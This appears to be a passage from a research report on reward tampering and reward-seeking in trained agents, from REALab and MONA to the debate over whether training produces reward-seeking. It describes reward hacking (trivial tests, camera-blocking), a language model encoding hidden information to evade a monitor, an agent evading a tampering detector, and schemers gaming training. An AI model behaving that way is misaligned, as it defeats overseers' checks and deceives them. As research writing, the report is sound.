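Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In their setting, a supervisor rates each action by how good its long-term consequences are likely to be. The agent can therefore choose the action with the highest rating without adding up future rewards, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to 0.

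This still leaves an incentive to tamper. Suppose an agent can either work or press a button that adds 10 to the next recorded rating. The supervisor rates working at 1 and pressing the button at 0. The recorded rating is 1 for working and 0 + 10 = 10 for pressing the button, so training will teach the agent to press it.

A supervisor could avoid this by rating every proposed action before the agent carried it out, but that would be slow. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one and asks for a rating of the other. Training then adjusts only the probability of the rated action. Suppose the agent works half the time and presses the button half the time. Whichever action is being rated, the agent has just pressed the button in half of cases, which adds 5 to the average rating. Working therefore averages 1 + 5 = 6 and pressing averages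 0 + 5 = 5. The difference is 1, as it would be without the button, so training favours working.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to every rating, whichever action the agent asked about. If the button added 10 only to ratings of button-pressing, the averages would be 1 for working and 5 for pressing, and the method would fail. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate this assumption. For example, an assistant that persuaded its user to approve of manipulation would raise some ratings more than others.

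They tested the method in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that Ramana Kumar and colleagues built for studying tampering. REALab stores the agent's numerical feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing or throwing a block. In the main task, small apples were worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lay behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback was ever off by more than 10.

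| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards that the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

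The last agent in the table had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6 percent probably reflects accidents. The policy-gradient version of decoupled approval, which adjusts the probability of each action directly, did no worse.

Most of the improvement came from using approval without looking ahead, and the rest came from decoupling. Agents trained on ordinary approval did not go out of their way to reach the blocks, but they threw one if they came across it while collecting apples. Agents trained on decoupled approval generally ignored the blocks.

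The detector was a neural network trained to recognise tampering, and it ended any episode in which it rated tampering as likely. It worked well on an agent that had not trained against it, but the agent that had learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes.

Each result is an average of only two training runs, although the differences are large. The approval ratings came from a network already trained on the true rewards, so they were far more reliable than a person's might be on a complicated task. The agents were neural networks playing a video game, not language models.

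### Approval without hindsight

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to a language model in *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval). It targets multi-step reward hacks, in which an early action earns little but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such actions because it credits each one with the whole return that follows. MONA credits an action only with r + A, where r is its immediate reward and A is an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later on. The agent can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is a good idea. The overseer does not have to recognise a hack, because if its first step doesn't look useful, that step earns no approval and later rewards do not reinforce it. Unlike in decoupled approval, the overseer rates the action the agent actually takes.

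One of their tests was a small grid based on an idea by Stuart Armstrong. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. Its designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The agent can use one box to block the camera's view and then push both into the hole. If the intended solution took 5 steps and the hack took 15, the agent would earn 0.95 from the intended solution and 1.85 from the hack.

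An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. The MONA agent, which looked only one step ahead and received approval based on the intended solution, pushed in one box. With less accurate approval, the agent had to look further ahead to complete the task, but there was still a range of planning lengths at which it did so without hacking. MONA also removed the hack from an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so it must have worked by changing what training rewarded, and not just by keeping the agent from discovering the hack.

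The other experiments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, in tasks with two steps. In the first task, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing trivial tests. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorted the list. It earned less measured reward than the other model but did better on a separate set of thorough tests. To give both models room to improve, the researchers had told them to act as bad programmers, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

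In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's finances predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The model trained in the ordinary way scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, describing the same finances less favourably for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application did not affect its decisions.

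The experiment by Farquhar and colleagues shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but the monitor, which penalised any mention of nationality, may not have been the reason for it. They present the result as a case of a model learning to evade a monitor. However, in one run they reversed the penalty by mistake, so that the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information in its tone. They think the model probably already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

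MONA also requires approval to be a prediction of how good an action's results will be, made without observing them. In another version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on how well a fixed copy of the model made the decision from the summary. This brought back the incentive that MONA was meant to remove, and the model in training again learned to hint at nationality because hints improved the copy's decisions.

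This restriction also limits what an agent can learn with MONA. In theory, perfect approval would lead to the best possible policy, and approval based on an expert's prospects would lead to one at least as good as the expert's. But an agent cannot easily learn a good strategy that its overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol. Top players at first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. The researchers think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

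MONA does not prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the model could still have written a program that only returned the answers needed to pass its tests. The model could also try to mislead the overseer about what it was doing. Developers can limit this by dividing a task into steps small enough for the overseer to judge.

Among these designs, only MONA was tested with a large language model in its original experiments, in episodes two steps long. In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against training current systems with MONA because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify the loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first, but warned that a model trained against a monitor may learn to avoid detection, as the agent in REALab had.

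MONA removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning itself creates. A model that has acquired a goal or character from other parts of its training may pursue a hack that MONA never rewarded. Inoculation prompting, a method for language models, changes the instructions a model receives in training but leaves the incentive to hack in place.

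## Small trained agents that fix on a rewarding state, 1998 to 2026

A trained agent can get stuck in a rewarding state without planning to, even when there is no incentive that its designers could remove. The CoastRunners boat kept circling its lagoon because circling had earned points before. Experiments with small agents show several ways this can happen, though some of the agents only appear to be wireheading.

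### Rewards that an agent can collect in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The goal was 1,000 metres from the start, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), so an untrained agent would hardly ever reach it by chance. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore gave extra rewards along the way, a method called shaping. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning reward on the part of each circle that led toward the goal and losing none on the rest.

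Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate the problem with a row of four states leading to a goal. Each step earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designers add 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 and a step back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns 1 and leaves the agent where it started. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more by repeating this than by going to the goal.

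The slides explain a solution by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designers give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In Klassen's example, γ is 1 and the four states have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A step forward still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. Going forward and back therefore earns a total of −2, as it did before the designers added any extra reward.

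The rule works because the potentials cancel. On a path from s₀ through s₁ to s₂, the first extra reward is γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀). The second, discounted by one step, is γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The s₁ terms cancel, as do those for every later state. If the potential at the end is zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every policy that starts from s₀ loses the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from a simple rescaling of all rewards, no other change preserves the best policy in every task.

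A good potential is a rough estimate of how much reward lies ahead. In a grid Klassen describes, each step gives a reward of −1 and about 80 percent of moves go in the intended direction, so a state eight squares from the goal gets a potential of −8/0.8 = −10. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given extra rewards based on these potentials makes the same updates as one that has the potentials built into its initial value estimates, which experience can correct.

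The guarantee covers only which policy is best, and a learner may still fail to find it. Shaping is also less necessary than it was in 1998. About 20 years later, newer algorithms learned to ride to the goal without it.

### Estimates that are too high

An agent can also fix on a state that has never paid well, if its value estimate for that state is too high. Q-learning is prone to this error. Its update rule for the estimate of action a in state s is

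Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The term max Q(s′, a′) is the agent's highest estimate for any action in the next state.

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, all with a true value of 0. The agent's estimates contain independent random errors that average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 1.5. With two actions it would average about 0.6, and with 100 about 2.5. The agent picks the action it overrates most, and the update passes that error back to its estimate for the previous state.

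The highest of several value estimates can be too high even when their errors are not independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) considers m actions with the same true value, where the errors in the estimates average to zero across the actions but are not all zero. If the average squared error is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), which is one third for ten actions and a C of 1.

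Experience often corrects such errors. An agent that tries an overrated action gets less than it expected and lowers its estimate. Exploration that favours highly rated actions can therefore reduce overestimation. However, an agent that learns only from a fixed record of past behaviour cannot test its estimates by trying the actions.

Even with repeated trials, an agent may correct an error very slowly. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) applied Q-learning to roulette, with 170 possible bets and the option of walking away with $0. Almost every $1 bet loses about 5 cents on average, so walking away is best. Each trial updated the estimates for all 171 actions. After 100,000 trials, the estimated value of every bet was still more than $22, or nearly $10 with a step size that shrank more slowly.

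The estimates stayed high because each was updated using the highest of them. After placing a bet, the player is back at the table, so the new estimate for that bet includes 0.95 times the highest current estimate. If the highest estimate is $20, the new estimate for a typical bet averages −0.05 + 0.95 × 20 = $18.95. Replacing a $20 estimate with this value would remove only about a twentieth of the error, and after n trials each update moved the estimate only 1/n of the way there.

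Double Q-learning, van Hasselt's remedy, keeps two sets of estimates, each learned from separate experiences. To update the first set, the algorithm uses that set to choose the best next action but takes the action's value from the second set. In the example with ten actions, the second set's error for the chosen action averages 0, so the bias disappears. If the actions differ in true value, the algorithm will sometimes choose a worse one, and the estimated value can be too low.

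In roulette, double Q-learning approached the correct values much faster than Q-learning. In a small grid world, its estimate for the starting state was hardly more accurate than Q-learning's after 10,000 steps, but it chose much better actions. An agent's choices depend on how its estimates compare with each other, so overestimation can send it to the wrong place only if some estimates are raised more than others.

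The same problem affected DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network, even in Atari games without randomness. Van Hasselt and colleagues compared DQN with a double version in six games. DQN's estimates ended up well above the returns it obtained. In two games with extreme overestimation, its scores fell when the overestimation began, while the double version learned much more stably. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many reinforcement learning algorithms.

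An agent that overestimates the value of a state could keep returning to it without getting any extra reward there, and an observer who saw only this behavior could mistake it for wireheading. The agent in Redish's model of addiction also has an inflated estimate, but a drug keeps pushing that estimate up.

### The noisy television

When a task seldom gives any reward, designers may add a bonus for exploring. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) gave an agent a curiosity bonus for reaching images that were hard to predict. A network predicted certain features of the next image, and the bonus was the squared difference between the predicted and actual features. This error concerns images, unlike the reward prediction error that drives learning.

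Curiosity alone worked well in many games. One version of the agent collected more points than a random player in 75 percent of the Atari games, although it never trained on points. In Breakout, for example, dying resets the bricks to a familiar pattern, so the agent learned to stay alive.

This bonus has a weakness, which is that some observations never become predictable. Suppose a screen shows 0 or 1 at random. The best possible prediction is 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 every time. A familiar wall gives an error close to 0. Once the agent has learned to predict the rest of its surroundings, the screen gives it the most reward.

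Burda and colleagues tested agents in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and earned a reward of 1 for reaching it. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while those that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning became drastically slower, though some agents did eventually reach the goal consistently. The researchers added the television to create this distraction because they had not seen it in their ordinary games.

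The agent in this experiment hacked its reward but did not tamper with it. Its view of the maze was accurate, the program computed the bonus as written, and the television was unpredictable.

The noisy-TV problem dates back to work by Schmidhuber in 1991, according to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021). He proposed rewarding an agent for reducing its prediction errors, since it cannot get better at predicting random noise. *Beyond Surprise* (2023) tested a later curiosity method that was supposed to avoid the problem, using an agent that carried a television and could watch it at any time. Watching still earned the largest bonuses, and the agent did no better than an ordinary one without curiosity. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) calls the problem open and returns to rewarding progress in learning.

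### Snakes that eat a "drug"

In *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) tried to produce something like addiction in the game Snake. The snake grows when it eats a seed, and the game ends if it hits a wall or itself. The researchers added a second item they called a drug. A seed was worth 20 points and made the snake one cell longer. A weaker drug was worth 30 points and added four cells, and a stronger one was worth 120 points and added eight.

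The drug gave a large immediate reward but used up space on the grid. The grid had 64 cells and the snake began with 4, leaving 60 to fill. Each seed earned 20 points and filled one cell, so a perfect player could earn 60 × 20 = 1,200 points from seeds. The stronger drug earned 120 points but filled 8 cells, so filling the same space with it would earn at most 60/8 × 120 = 900 points. The weaker drug would earn at most 450. Behzadan and colleagues defined addictive behaviour as compulsively pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total.

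The researchers trained some Q-learning agents with each drug and others with a baseline item that gave no points and added no length, repeating each training process 20 times. The baseline agents scored significantly higher than the drug agents, whose scores levelled off. Agents with either drug ate slightly more of it than seeds, but the difference was not significant.

This is weak evidence of addiction. The baseline game was easier, because a snake that ran into the drug by accident did not grow. An agent that usually crashes long before it fills the grid might also be right to take 120 points while it can. Behzadan and colleagues suggest their agents may have settled on a balanced but poor policy, which more exploration could correct.

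The theory also matches the experiment poorly. The researchers derived a condition that should be enough to produce addiction, (k − 1)/γ > 60, where k is the drug's reward divided by a seed's. They wrote that the stronger drug met this condition, but with a k of 6 and a γ of 0.9, the left side is only 5.6. They also started from Redish's model but left out its main feature, a surge that learning cannot cancel. Their drug was an item with a larger reward and a penalty.

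### A reward with a ceiling

An agent receives reward from the noisy television for as long as it watches, so designers might try to prevent such fixations by limiting the total reward an agent can receive. Metoyer tested this with the grid-world agents that could relieve their own artificial needs.

In the main task, an agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Its reward was 1 − 0.9t/640 for reaching the goal at step t, and 0 if it failed. Metoyer added a version of Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward with three needs: seeing new views, picking things up, and opening or closing doors. Each need ranged from 0 to 1, started at 0.5 and grew a little at every step. A new view lowered the first need by 0.1, and picking something up or moving a door lowered the matching need to 0.

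As in the original theory, the reward r is the fall in the drive D, which here depends on the three needs h₁, h₂ and h₃:

D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

r = D(before) − D(after)

At the start, D is 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Ignoring growth, picking up the key would remove one need and give a reward of 0.25. Some agents also had a reset action that set all three needs to 0. Using it immediately gave a reward of 0.75.

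However often an agent uses the reset, this reward cannot pay more than 0.75 in an episode. Over three steps, without discounting, the agent receives

(D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + (D₂ − D₃) = D₀ − D₃

The middle terms cancel, as the potentials do in the shaping rule. The drive cannot be negative, so the total is at most D₀, or 0.75. Resetting the drive to 0 does not raise this limit, because the agent loses as much reward while the needs grow again as the next reset will return. Discounting can only lower the total, because D₁ then appears once as −D₁ and once as γD₁, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁, and the same is true of each later drive.

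An agent that never solves the task can therefore earn no more than 0.75. Metoyer compared this with the return from solving it in 200 sampled layouts for each task. In each layout, the agent took the shortest route to the goal, used the reset at the start and, if it helped, used it again just before the end. The lowest return in any layout was 1.46.

Metoyer trained the agents with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, for 2 million steps per run. Half of the settings used advantage normalisation, which rescales the algorithm's learning signals within each small batch of experience. A run counted as solving the task if the agent reached the goal in at least 90 percent of episodes near the end of training.

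| Growth of needs per step | Rescaling | Runs that solved the task with the reset | Runs that solved it without the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | On | 1 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/160 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| 1/40 | On | 1 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| 1/40 | Off | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| All settings | | 2 of 80 | 71 of 80 |

A second task involved finding a key, unlocking a door and picking up a ball. None of the 20 runs with the reset succeeded, while all 20 without it did.

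The agents with the reset usually picked up the key in the main task, but they opened the door in only 14 to 17 percent of episodes. They kept their needs low and got a total return of about 0.7, less than half of what they could have earned by solving the task.

The agents' main failure was that they did not learn the task, so it would be too strong to say that they chose to wirehead. Metoyer measured the randomness of their policies by entropy, which reaches its maximum of 1.95 when all seven actions are equally likely. Median entropy was between 1.84 and 1.94 in the four settings. A completely random agent would use the reset on 14 percent of steps. The trained agents used it on 6 to 10 percent of steps when needs grew slowly and on 19 to 27 percent when needs grew quickly, so training did affect their use of the reset. For comparison, Metoyer cites a 2026 experiment by Hilda Osei in which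 a network in a cleaning task exploited a sensor to get nearly the maximum reward but never achieved the true objective.

The failure was not due to lack of opportunity, since the agent reached the goal at least once in 79 of the 80 runs with the reset, and within about 27,000 steps in half of the 80. Metoyer suggests that a nearly random agent presses the reset often enough to collect most of the 0.75 anyway. The reward for reaching the goal is rare, and may have little influence on learning when the agent gets frequent rewards for relief. Metoyer did not test this explanation.

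A large enough penalty for using the reset solved the problem. With needs growing by 1/160 per step and rescaling on, a penalty of 0.01 per press raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 3 out of 20. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 succeeded, although agents in seven of them still used the reset at least once per episode on average. They learned more slowly than agents without a reset. In a simplified version of the task, an ideal planner would stop using the reset once the penalty exceeded about 0.011, well below the 0.1 that worked for the trained agents.

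The homeostatic reward helped as long as the agent could not use a reset to satisfy its needs directly. With the same settings, 11 of 20 runs succeeded on the task reward alone. All 20 succeeded when Metoyer added the homeostatic reward, but only 1 did when Metoyer also added the reset.

Metoyer also found reward cycles in agents that had no reset. With rescaling on, some agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again. None of 20 runs ended in this cycle when needs grew by 1/160 per step, but 9 did at 1/40 and 18 at 1/30. Unlike the bicycle's circles, this cycle produced no net gain in reward. At a still faster growth rate, agents caught in it kept one need low while the other two stayed near their maximum, and they lost more than 1 point of homeostatic reward per episode. With rescaling off, no agent farmed the homeostatic reward.

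Metoyer recorded predictions before most of the experiments, and 9 of the 23 hypotheses failed. Two of the failed hypotheses were that agents in the second task would also end up repeating a cycle, and that a penalty of 0.1 would leave most runs unable to solve the main task. Metoyer calculated the figure of 1.46 after the experiments, and it covers only the sampled layouts. The experiments used two small tasks and one algorithm, PPO, which gives agents a small bonus for acting randomly. Metoyer never varied this bonus, so it is unclear how much it contributed to the nearly random policies.

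## Does training on reward produce an agent that wants reward? The debate since 2021

AIXI wants reward by definition, but any goals a trained network has come from adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Since 2021, writers on AI safety have debated whether a trained agent is likely to want reward.

### Where the credit goes

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes (2021) considered an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it, as Byrnes believes the human brain does. The agent chooses plans that it estimates to have high value. It can learn about its reward function only by receiving rewards, because it cannot use the function to score a plan it has only imagined.

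Byrnes compares the update rule to a simple-minded demon that edits the agent's desires. The demon doesn't understand the world, so if the agent rates a situation at 10 and then receives a reward of −5, the demon might just lower the rating of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. An agent that was thinking about food when an unexpected reward arrived would come to want food. It would come to want reward only if it was thinking about reward and that thought received some of the credit.

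Byrnes expects the thought of reward to receive little credit in many cases. One reason is timing. Credit may go mainly to whatever came just before the surprise, and the reward signal comes too late for that. Another reason is blocking, the effect that kept rats from learning about a sound when a light already predicted their food. Suppose a child has learned that candy brings a reward of 1, and later finds out that eating candy also causes certain signals in the brain. The child already expects the full reward, so the prediction error is 0 and the idea of brain signals gains no value. Blocking is well established in animals, but extending it to an abstract idea like "my reward signal" is a conjecture.

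An agent can therefore know about a reward without wanting it. Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, gives the example of a person who never smokes because they don't want to become addicted. Hearing about cigarettes changes what the person predicts without creating the desire that smoking would.

By the same reasoning, designers could make an agent that does want its reward. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), Byrnes describes an AI whose reward comes from a button on a wall. Its designers would have to press the button a few times while the AI watched, and make sure no other source of reward outweighed it. Byrnes thinks a few presses would be enough for an AI that learned as people do, since a person can plan a return to a restaurant after one delicious meal. The AI would then work for whoever controlled the button until it could seize the button.

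Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive to wirehead, in which an agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. In 2021 Byrnes expected agents to have the weak drive. Byrnes's 2025 essay puts more emphasis on the danger of continued learning, which keeps pushing an agent's desires closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. An agent could resist by avoiding certain experiences or altering its own learning process. Byrnes expects most agents to want to resist, because new desires would interfere with their present ones, but points out that people often welcome changes in what they want.

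### Reward as reinforcement

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that agents trained by deep reinforcement learning will not come to value reward above everything else. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if, given the choice, it reliably takes reward without completing its task rather than completing the task without reward. A model that does honest work because it expects a grader to check the work is reward-seeking as this report uses the term, but it may not be a reward optimizer. Turner's definition also covers some agents that are not reward-seeking, because it doesn't require an agent to have a concept of reward.

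The essay is about policy-gradient algorithms that do not use a model of the world. The simplest of these, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after an action a in state s by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, R is the return that followed, and α is the step size. The gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The return only determines how far the weights move, and the update does not require the network to represent reward.

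Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. According to Turner, each press strengthens the computations that led the robot to recognise the trash and pick it up. Turner argues that if the robot later learns that the button has this effect, it has no reason to press it, because thoughts about the button never contributed to its rewarded actions. Turner adds that nobody would expect a robot trained in a blue room to end up wanting blue walls.

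This argument depends on whether the cleaning robot ever covers its sensor. If it never does, no update can reinforce doing so. But if it covers the sensor with the cloth at random on one step in 1,000, it has a 63 percent chance of doing so at least once within 1,000 steps, and a 99 percent chance within 5,000. The higher reward would then make it more likely to cover the sensor again.

Turner's answer is to keep the reward button away from an AI until the AI can foresee what pressing it would do. A robot that cared about putting trash away would then refuse to press it, much as Hibbard refuses methamphetamine. This would work only if the designers knew where the AI could exploit the reward. OpenAI, for example, had not foreseen the lagoon in CoastRunners.

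One argument against Turner is that some reinforcement learning algorithms provably find the policy with the highest return. If a drug on the other side of the world gave enough reward, such an algorithm would produce an agent that travels there to take it. Turner replies that these proofs rely on conditions that do not hold in the real world, where a robot that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

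Another argument is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should produce agents that want reward. Turner responds that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing people who pursue genetic fitness. Similarly, if agents are rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object in a room, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Selection alone therefore does not determine what an agent will want, though the agent could still want reward.

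Turner also described how an agent could come to want reward. If someone eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be, the reward will reinforce that thought along with thoughts about pizza. Turner guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would rather feel the pleasure of eating pizza without having any than eat pizza and feel no pleasure. Turner predicted in the essay that intelligent agents would value reward to some extent, but less than other things. Turner had not yet analysed what would happen if training began with a language model.

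### Running past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was the only source of reward and was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end, because they had learned to go right.

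The researchers call this goal misgeneralization: an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. This failure became much less common when the coin was placed randomly in just 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment, training agents with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of each level. These agents could find a coin anywhere.

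Langosco and colleagues found similar mistakes in other games. An agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, and it chose the gem 89 percent of the time. In another maze, agents earned reward only for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agents often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although this gained them nothing.

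These results support Turner's claim that an agent can get high reward in training while pursuing something that is only correlated with reward. They do not show what an agent would do if it understood how its reward worked, because the CoinRun agents saw only images of the game and had no way to learn about the program that computed their reward.

The remedy also suggests how training could produce reward-seeking. Varying the coin's position helped because running right no longer always led to reward. If designers also vary the tasks, so that a model writes code, solves equations and drafts letters, one obvious thing the tasks share is that they are all scored. Turner acknowledged that broad training might reinforce thoughts about reward for this reason, but noted that it would select just as strongly for agents that simply did the rewarded tasks.

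### A planner inside the network

The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that even a simple training algorithm can produce a network that pursues reward. If only the left of two levers gives reward, REINFORCE can teach a basic network with no inputs to pull the left lever. If training then stops and the reward moves to the right lever, the network will keep pulling the left one.

Gwern contrasts this with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next. The network receives its past rewards as input, and the levers swap rewards from time to time during training. It learns a procedure for finding out which lever gives reward, so even after its weights are fixed, it might respond to a swap by pulling the wrong lever five times and then changing to the other.

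Five failures could be a sensible number. Suppose the better lever pays 80 percent of the time and the worse one 20 percent. A failure is then four times as likely if the payoffs have switched. If the odds of a switch were 1 to 1,000 before the first failure, five failures in a row would multiply them by 4⁵ = 1,024, making a switch slightly more likely than not. The training algorithm can produce a network that behaves as though it does this calculation, even though the algorithm itself does not do it.

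This is a good objection to any argument that a network can't pursue reward because the algorithm that trained it doesn't plan. It doesn't show that such a network would choose reward over its task, because in this game the task is to get reward. But a cleaning robot with a similar network might have learned to repeat whatever recently earned the most reward. If the robot could observe its reward and once covered its sensor by accident, it might keep covering the sensor without further training.

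Gwern also points out that evolution does not plan but produced people who do. This is compatible with Turner's use of the same example, since people plan mostly for things other than genetic fitness. An inner planner could likewise pursue reward or something that correlated with reward during training.

Gwern and Turner also disagree about AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays games such as Go by searching through possible future moves. Gwern describes it as optimising reward, but Turner does not, because its search relies on learned estimates of how good each position is. AlphaZero does search for moves that lead to a win, but its model of the world contains only the game, so it cannot consider tampering with the score.

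### Motives that earn the same reward

Whether training is likely to produce reward-seeking also depends on which other motives would earn as much reward. Redwood Research considers reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because the goal is simple and an agent pursuing it does no unnecessary reasoning about how to achieve some further goal.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a training-gamer if it understands how its training works and aims for reward on the current episode. A schemer is a training-gamer that does this to gain power later, for itself or other AIs. Carlsmith's main reason for concern is that many different goals could lead a model to scheme if doing well in training is a good way to gain power, while a model that performs well without scheming needs much more specific goals.

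Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25 percent that scheming would be a substantial part of why a model performed well in training. The estimate is for a somewhat better than human model that pursues coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained with standard methods on long, varied, real-world tasks. Models that want reward for its own sake don't count as schemers in this estimate. A schemer has to work out why reward would help it and watch for opportunities to escape, which may lower its performance. This is a reason to expect training to favour simple reward-seekers over schemers, though it could also favour models that don't think about training at all.

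Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research brought these possibilities together in 2025 in the behavioural selection model. It predicts that training will favour motives whose effects cause training to preserve or strengthen them. For a model that writes code, a simplified version of their causal graph is

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term outcomes

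A reward model is a network trained to judge answers, and its score counts toward the reward along with the test results. A motive's influence in deployment is how much it affects what the model does once it is in use. Training strengthens whatever produced the rewarded actions, so reward increases the influence of the motives behind them.

Suppose a model's program earns 1 point for each of ten tests it passes, one of the tests is wrong, and the reward model gives up to 5 more points for an answer that looks good. A model that does what its developers intended might pass the nine correct tests, report that it failed the tenth, and get 4 points from the reward model, for a total of 13. A capable enough model with any of the following motives could get all 15.

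| Motive | Why it leads to 15 points | Likely behaviour in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The model wants reward | It probably continues to do what it thinks training would reward |
| Scheming | The model wants a long-term outcome and expects that being deployed will help | It tries to gain lasting power |
| A mixture of narrower motives | The model wants to pass every test, right or wrong, and to impress the reward model | It depends on the motives, and may be much the same as in training |

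These motives earn identical rewards, so training on reward does not favor one over another. Any difference has to come from how easily a network acquires each motive, or from how developers choose which models to deploy. Mallen and Shlegeris compare this to updating a prior belief on evidence, with reward as the evidence. A trained model can still end up with a motive that earns slightly less if the network was much more likely to acquire it in the first place. For example, a model that starts out behaving as its developers intended may never try the hack that would earn the other 2 points.

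A mixture of narrow motives may be quick to learn and to use, but it can fail on unfamiliar tasks. When that happens, training may favour a more general motive such as reward-seeking. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a few narrow motives may be enough.

Developers can also offer a model high reward for doing something harmful and see whether it accepts. A reward-seeker would accept, and its developers might then retrain it, but a schemer that wanted to be deployed would have a reason to refuse. Such tests could therefore remove reward-seekers while leaving schemers in place.

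The graph also shows that training does not favour every form of wireheading. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file that records its rewards. Training will strengthen this motive if the model earns the number by passing tests, but editing the log without changing the reward used in training will not. The cleaning robot's cloth is different because the false reading affects that reward.

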